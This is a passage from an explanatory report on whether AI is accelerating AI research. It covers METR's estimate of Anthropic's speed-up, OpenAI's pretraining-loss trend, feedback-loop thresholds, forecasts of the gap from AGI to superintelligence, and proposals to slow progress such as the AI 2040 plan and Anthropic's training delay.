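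That interval doesn't cover every source of doubt. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggest, which would make later progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

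The estimate also depends on which models are considered. In autumn 2026, Anthropic had not released its strongest models, so outsiders who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump at Mythos and no other change. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It had access to Anthropic's figures on training compute, staff numbers and algorithmic efficiency, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it thinks other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025. AI progress has sped up before without much self-improvement. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability accelerated around the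 time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, which allows only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, didn't accelerate. A new training method can therefore produce a burst of progress, and researchers have to rule that out before they attribute an acceleration to AI.

METR's staff conducted about 15 interviews and took no payment from Anthropic, although the company gave them free use of its models. They found that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that it would soon contribute more on its own. They found no shortage of ideas, chips or data that seemed likely to stop further progress within 12 months, but they were not confident in this conclusion and had changed their minds about such bottlenecks several times as they learned more.

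Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This reason is plausible, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement on the most important question, how much of the acceleration came from AI.

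METR's access did let it challenge Anthropic's public claims. In August Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version of the same document to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one measure. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

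Public records of discoveries could provide evidence that doesn't depend on a company's internal data or on benchmarks. In an August 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined such records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had made discoveries more frequent. This approach avoids self-reports, but a sudden run of discoveries could come from more people or more computing power, and ten small improvements to an algorithm may matter less than one large one. Faster discoveries in mathematics would also be weak evidence about AI research, where results are often harder to check.

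### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026 OpenAI published evidence of a much sharper change. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows how well its models predict unseen text after pretraining, before reinforcement learning or other later training. OpenAI measures this by log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

1. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token.
2. The computer takes the probability of the token that actually came next and calculates its negative logarithm. A probability of 100% gives 0, and 50% gives 0.69.
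3. The average over all the tokens is the loss, so lower is better.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. With natural logarithms, this means GPT-3.5 typically assigned the correct token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 40%. OpenAI associates losses below 0.8 with its models' breakthroughs in cybersecurity and mathematics.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for 13 OpenAI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

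This doesn't mean that AI research at OpenAI became seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously during that time, mostly through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. The factor of seven therefore compares 2026 with a period when OpenAI made most of its progress outside pretraining.

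The sudden fall may also have come from a backlog of human research. gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Suppose researchers discover improvements worth 0.05 each year, but technical problems keep them out of any large model for two years. The model that finally uses them could show three years of gains, or 0.15, in one step, even though the pace of research never changed. Unused computing power would make the jump larger.

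OpenAI largely agrees with this explanation. In a footnote to its post, it attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI adds that AI played a meaningful part in designing its latest models. A backlog eventually runs out, so if loss kept falling at the 2026 rate for another year or two, that would be much better evidence of self-improvement than the first ten months are.

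The measurements have weaknesses too. OpenAI tests its models on a small amount of its own code. Zvi also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change would hide some of the earlier progress and exaggerate the later acceleration. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Zvi doubts it.

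### How strong the loop must be

Even if AI caused all of these speed-ups, they wouldn't show that progress could keep accelerating without more staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the feedback would have to be. Self-sustaining acceleration requires

r × (gain in research productivity per index point) × 6.5 > 1

Here r is the returns to research, and the index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, estimated by comparing models trained with different amounts of computing power. Doubling the computing power raises the score by about 4.5 points, and multiplying it by 2.72 (the base of natural logarithms) raises it by 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They set r at 1, so each index point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5,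 or about 15%.

To see why, suppose a company builds a model that scores one point higher and makes the company's research 15% more productive. If r is 1, the company's algorithms eventually become about 15% more efficient than they would have been, which raises the score by another point. The second point leads to a third, and so on. If each point raised research productivity by less than 15%, every gain would be smaller than the one before.

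Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's actual strength by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in that period, studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% a point, compounded over the 16 points.

At 9%, each point of progress leads to a little over half a point more. An outside improvement worth one point would lead to further gains of 0.56, 0.32, 0.18 and so on, for a total approaching 2.3 points including the original. The loop would more than double the effect of new chips or staff, but it would need a continuing supply of them. Anthropic's progress could therefore be twice as fast as before without being self-sustaining.

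The 9% average for that period is more likely to be too high than too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. That gain also describes people's own work, which is only one part of research, and it comes from users of Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for a different model. If the true gain was twofold, the average would be about 4% a point.

But an average can hide a recent increase. In the latest staff reports, the reported figure doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's newest internal model. Taken literally, that would put the gain per point above the 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher. Informal polls are far too weak to establish this, but the example shows that the loop could become self-sustaining while the average since 2025 still looked safely low. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain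 per point is rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold also depends on r, and published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. The table shows how much difference the value of r makes. The percentages compound continuously, so 15% per point multiplies to a factor of about 12 over 16 points.

| Returns to research (r) | Gain needed per index point | Gain needed over 16 points |
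|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (computer chess) | 18% | 19-fold |
| 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% | 12-fold |
| 1.2 (Davidson and Houlden) | 13% | 8-fold |
| 1.89 (language models) | 8% | 3.7-fold |

With the highest of these values, a true fourfold gain would be enough. The 6.5 is also uncertain, because many algorithmic improvements work best on larger computers and might bring smaller gains if the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and their evidence supports the view that the loop is below the threshold but doesn't show how far below.

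### Two readings of the same year

Naam thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself, and estimates that it would have to be five to ten times as strong to do so and even stronger to run away. If he is right, Cunningham and colleagues' equation, with r at 1, implies that 16 points of progress made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That is far below what Anthropic's staff report but close to the outside estimate for engineering in early 2026.

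METR's findings give Naam some support. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, it has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. If research productivity rose by the same factor over 16 points, the loop is between four and five times too weak. But researchers duplicate each other's work, so a company may need much more than 1.7 times the research effort to progress 1.7 times as fast. If doubling the pace takes four times the effort, AI must have raised research effort almost threefold, and the loop is only a little over two times too weak.

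Much of Naam's evidence is about how long AI can work without help, which is another reason to doubt that his estimate is a good guide to the near future. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, and assistance can become much more valuable before AI can finish long tasks alone. A factor of five to ten is also only two or three doublings, which could take one year or ten depending on how quickly the gain per index point is rising. Nobody has measured that rate well. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

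By contrast, forecasters at the AI Futures Project treat the acceleration at Anthropic as a sign that AI will soon take over the research itself. According to Naam, they say events are following *AI 2027* more closely than even they expected. Zvi writes that the speed-up METR found puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario.

Naam replies that *AI 2027* expected AI to complete 11-hour tasks with 80% reliability by July 2026, while OpenAI's models managed only about 15 minutes on real research tasks, 44 times less. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the scenario's figure refers to coding tasks like METR's. For those tasks, Naam's own extrapolation from the Epoch index gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about 11 hours. The AI Futures Project has the stronger case on how much AI speeds up research when people are involved, but Naam is more convincing about how far AI is from doing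 research without them.

AI companies could narrow the disagreement by running the kind of experiment that Cunningham and colleagues request, a randomised trial that measures how much research productivity rises with model capability. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others a model that scores ten points lower, with the same number of chips for each team's experiments. If r is 1, the loop would be self-sustaining only if the teams with the newest model were nearly five times as productive as the others.

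## How long the step from AGI to superintelligence could take

Superintelligence might follow AGI within months or take more than a decade. Very different combinations of AGI date and gap can put it in the same year:

| AGI arrives | What happens next | Gap | Superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | AI learns new skills slowly and the supply of chips grows slowly | 12 years | 2040 |
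| 2034 | Better software and more chips speed up progress moderately | 6 years | 2040 |
| 2039 | AI does all the research and software improves explosively | 1 year | 2040 |

People would have 12 years to get used to AI about as capable as themselves in the first case, and only one year in the last.

The time from AGI to superintelligence depends on how far apart they are in capability and how fast AI improves in between. If the distance equals ten years of progress at the recent rate, AI would cover it in one year by improving ten times as fast, or in five years by improving twice as fast. Nobody knows the distance, because no test marks the point where AI becomes "far better than the best people".

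Forecasters also measure from different starting points. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* defines takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. Assuming that training AGI would take about 10^31 operations with 2020 algorithms, it gives a 40% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 70% chance that it lasts less than three. The step from AGI to superintelligence begins at about the point where this takeoff ends. The paper's best guess is that this step would take less than a year, unless people choose to go slower.

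AI may also take over AI research before it can do all other intellectual work. Much of the acceleration would then happen before AGI, and AI could already be superhuman at most things by the time it matched humans at the rest. The step from AGI to superintelligence would be short even if the whole acceleration had taken years.

### Estimates of a short gap

Davidson and Houlden simulated what happens after AI takes over all AI research while the stock of chips stays fixed. Their result depends on three uncertain quantities:

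- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as AI does all the research. They allow for anything from 2 to 32 times.
- Returns to research (r) determine whether progress then accelerates or fades. Their central value is slightly above 1.
- The distance to the limit is how much better software can get. They put it at 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

They ran simulations with many random combinations of these values and concluded that there is about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. A "year of progress" here includes the usual gains from both extra chips and better software, although all the gains in the simulations come from software.

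The two probabilities differ so much because fitting three years of progress into one doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Suppose software normally accounts for half of AI progress, and AI makes software improve eight times as fast. Software alone then produces progress at four times the previous overall rate, so three years' worth takes nine months even without further acceleration. Ten years' worth would take two and a half years at that pace, so fitting it into one year requires a larger initial speed-up or a loop that keeps accelerating.

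In a discussion with readers, one author accepted that the distance to the limit is far more uncertain than the simulations allowed. A wider range would make very large intelligence explosions more likely. A shortage of chips for experiments would make them less likely, because the initial speed-up would be near the bottom of its range.

A simpler model by Davidson, which Lifland and colleagues used for their November forecast, predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone produces singular growth. Whether it does is the main point in dispute.

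The AI Futures Project's own model covers in more detail how AI would improve after it replaced human researchers. The main driver is research taste, because better AI chooses better experiments, which lead to better AI. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles each time effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) doubles. As before, β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. This loop can produce singular growth by itself if m is greater than β.

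In an earlier version of the model, 38% of simulations with Lifland's settings met this condition. A typical simulation took five years to get from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. Lifland's own median was two years and Kokotajlo's was one and a half. Both periods start before AGI, so they imply an even shorter step from AGI to superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasting model in August 2026 so that a company has to train a new AI model before it benefits from better software. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. The forecasting model still leaves out AI that improves chip design and builds chip factories, so Lifland expects a faster takeoff than it predicts. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, capped three-quarters of the simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years to allow for faster chip production. He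 also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of them, in case some steps have to happen one after another. These limits are guesses, so the forecasts still rely a good deal on judgement.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises an earlier version of the model because changing one number, which describes how time horizons accelerate, could move the predicted date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. This criticism applies less to the August version, which relies mostly on how much AI speeds up programmers. But a better estimate of when coding will be automated doesn't make the estimate of what happens afterwards any more certain.

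### Slow learners and a shortage of chips

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement (RSI), argues that the gap between AGI and superintelligence could be long even if AGI arrives soon. The argument starts from the difference between how fast AI thinks and how fast it learns. Today's models can reason 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a person, but they gain deep new skills only when a company trains the next model, which takes weeks or months. An AI that could do every step of building its successor would still have to wait for the chips to finish each training run.

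More chips would help, but the essay expects their supply to grow much more slowly from about 2032. Transistors are no longer shrinking much, and chipmakers can't quickly get more extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. By then companies will also be retiring large numbers of old chips, so part of each year's production will only replace them. Growth would pick up again when robots could build factories. The essay gives this sequence:

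1. Between 2028 and 2032, AI learns to build its successors without people. This leads to AGI that learns slowly.
2. By 2030–2034, AGI has made robots useful for almost any physical work, and manufacturers start to convert their factories to make them.
3. By 2034–2039, an industry run by AGI and robots can produce as many chips as human industry could.
4. If this industry doubles in size every year, it is about 1,000 times as large ten years later, between 2044 and 2050.

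With 1,000 times the computing power, AI could do research in months that would have taken centuries at the old pace. It would then find whatever new learning method superintelligence requires, if nobody had already found it.

The essay's dates are meant as an upper bound on how long superintelligence could take, though its title can give the wrong impression. The essay puts the chance of takeoff by 2032 at 50%, because someone could invent a better learning method at any time. Its main claim is that takeoff will happen by 2060 unless a ban, a pause or another disruption prevents it.

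Readers objected that investors wouldn't wait for AGI before paying for robot factories, since they had already put huge sums into data centres. One pointed out that robots are already a $50 billion industry and that optimists expect it to reach $2.5 trillion by 2035. The author replied that this fits the essay's timeline, in which robot production matches the car industry, with revenue of $2–3 trillion a year, between 2034 and 2039. Readers also doubted the chip slowdown, because chip companies are planning new factories and better designs.

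A more important weakness is the assumption that slow-learning AGI would find a better learning method hardly any sooner than people would. Millions of fast-thinking researchers might choose better experiments, even if each experiment took as long as before. If people needed 30 years to find the method and AGI only tripled the speed of the search, the search would take ten years. Forethought expects automated researchers to find such a method much sooner than that.

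The last step may be too optimistic, however, so the essay's upper bound is less certain than it looks. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that latency limits how large a training run of a given length can be, which means a thousand times as many chips can't make each run a thousand times as fast. If a run took two hours instead of three months, the limit would fall about a millionfold, to around 2 × 10^25 operations, a tenth the size of the largest runs of 2024. Companies could run many more experiments at once, but research in which each result depends on the last would speed up much less.

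### How progress could restart through the economy

If better software alone can't keep AI progress accelerating, reinvesting the money AI earns might. More capable AI produces more, and companies can spend part of the extra income on chips, data and research, which make AI more capable and increase its output again.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three versions of the feedback loop in *Three types of intelligence explosion*. In the first, AI improves only software. In the second, it also improves chip technology, and in the third, it also produces the chips. They argue that if the first loop faded, the second and third could still cause an explosion, though it might start more gradually. A software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while one involving the whole chip industry would spread power more widely because many countries and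 industries would take part.

Reinvesting profits doesn't guarantee that growth will accelerate. Companies have always done it, and none has grown without limit. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of a manufacturer that spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for research that makes production 3% more efficient. The research saves $300,000 a year, so it takes more than 16 years to pay for itself and can't fund a rapid series of further improvements.

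*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models when such loops are strong enough to make growth explosive. In the model, several areas of research help each other, as better chips help software researchers and better software helps chip designers. There is also an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

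Two loops that are each too weak to make gains grow can therefore do so together. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point of AI progress leads to about 0.56 more points through better research. Suppose the revenue from each point also bought enough chips to add another 0.5 points. Together, the loops would add 1.06 points for every point of progress, so the gains would grow instead of shrinking.

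The economic part would take much longer. A company can use a better algorithm in its next training run, but to gain through the economy it has to sell the new model, wait for customers to reorganise their work around it, and then order chips and wait, perhaps for years, for new data centres and factories. If the software gains from a new model arrived within six months and the economic gains after three years, progress could seem to fade for most of those three years and then pick up again.

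In a simple simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, AI takes over all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth reaches infinity within six years. A growth explosion therefore wouldn't require automating most of the economy first. But the infinity isn't literal, and delays in building factories, which growth models usually leave out, would slow the process. They also find that tasks AI can't do don't prevent the explosion if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough, which is similar to Tadepalli's second condition. Davidson and Houlden worked on both this paper and the software simulations, so the two results aren't independent.

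### How organisations could slow AI's effects

The economic loop depends on how quickly organisations can change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on its capabilities.

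For example, an AI might work out how a hospital could treat twice as many patients with the same staff. The hospital would still have to retrain people, replace its computer systems, agree on who is responsible for mistakes and satisfy its regulators. A better AI could write the plan faster without making any of these steps much shorter.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does tasks that a computer can check and how well it does open-ended ones. In an experiment that Kapoor helped run, reviewers rejected two research papers by AI agents, which is some evidence of that gap.

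This argument is stronger for the economic loop than for the software loop. If hospitals, banks and manufacturers adopt AI slowly, AI companies will earn less from them and have less to spend on chips. But an AI company can improve its software without waiting for them. It knows its own work, can change its own rules and gains a great deal by moving first. Anthropic, for example, handed most of its coding to Claude in little over a year. Slow adoption elsewhere could therefore delay the effects of superintelligence by many years but have little effect on when it is developed.

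Competition may also weaken this brake. A new company that builds its work around AI doesn't have to retrain anyone, and it could take customers from older rivals that change slowly. This would be harder in medicine, law or government, where rules often require a person to make the decision. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. These measures would help at any speed of progress, but would work best if AI's effects came slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

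### An agreement to wait until 2040

People could also lengthen the gap on purpose. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is a detailed scenario in which they do. Without government action, superintelligence in this scenario would arrive in 2030. The United States and China agree to hold it back, and it arrives in 2040. In a July interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo described four principles behind the plan:

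- Governments prevent an intelligence explosion, so that research continues at a more ordinary pace.
- AI companies publish how they train their models and what research they are doing, though customers' conversations stay private.
- Many companies and countries get access to advanced AI, and no small group has a monopoly.
- Governments can undo much of the build-up if the agreement fails.

In the scenario, AI reaches the level of top experts at virtually all tasks in the mid-2030s, and governments pause it there while researchers learn how to make superintelligence safe. Life still changes quickly during the pause. The economy roughly doubles each year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, while government payments support everyone else.

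The plan relies on each country being able to check what the other is doing. According to the plan, this is feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. It estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add at most about 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

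The fourth principle addresses the danger that chips would keep accumulating during a long pause. If the agreement collapsed after several years, companies might have 10 or 100 times as much computing power as when it began, and the explosion that the pause had prevented could then be even faster. To avoid this, the plan calls for destroying the data centres built since the agreement. This is one of its least convincing parts, because two rivals would have to give up enormously valuable equipment just when they had stopped trusting each other.

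Most critics doubt that governments would agree to the plan. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that politicians may never see AI and relations with China as a single problem, and that a frightened US government might simply take over the AI companies. The AI Futures Project itself puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15% chance of catastrophe even if it did.

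The 2040 date is also hard to justify. In the scenario, making AI safe becomes a proper science in 2038, people begin to trust AI in 2039, and they hand over control to it in 2040. This would leave most people very little time to understand the decision, let alone agree to it. Kokotajlo says the plan would allow the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers hadn't solved the problem, so the date is best read as an illustration of a ten-year delay.

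### What a six-week delay achieves

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and its alignment work, which aims to make AI act in line with human values and intentions. Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

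Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, six more weeks of research make the eventual training run about 13% more efficient. Anthropic may also have more chips by then. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since a company can lose much of its lead over competitors in six weeks even if the delay hardly changes when superintelligence arrives.

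A short wait has a larger effect if it applies to every new model. Lifland modelled this and estimates that if Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout takeoff, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later than it otherwise would, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei recommends for the whole industry, the delay would be about two months for AI research and about three and a half to five months for white-collar work. These estimates are very uncertain, and for the longer wait Lifland generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

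Outsiders also can't confirm that the pretraining delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the new run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. Because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something. The 14-day rule is also hard to check, because it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

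Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. Amodei considers a full pause impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.
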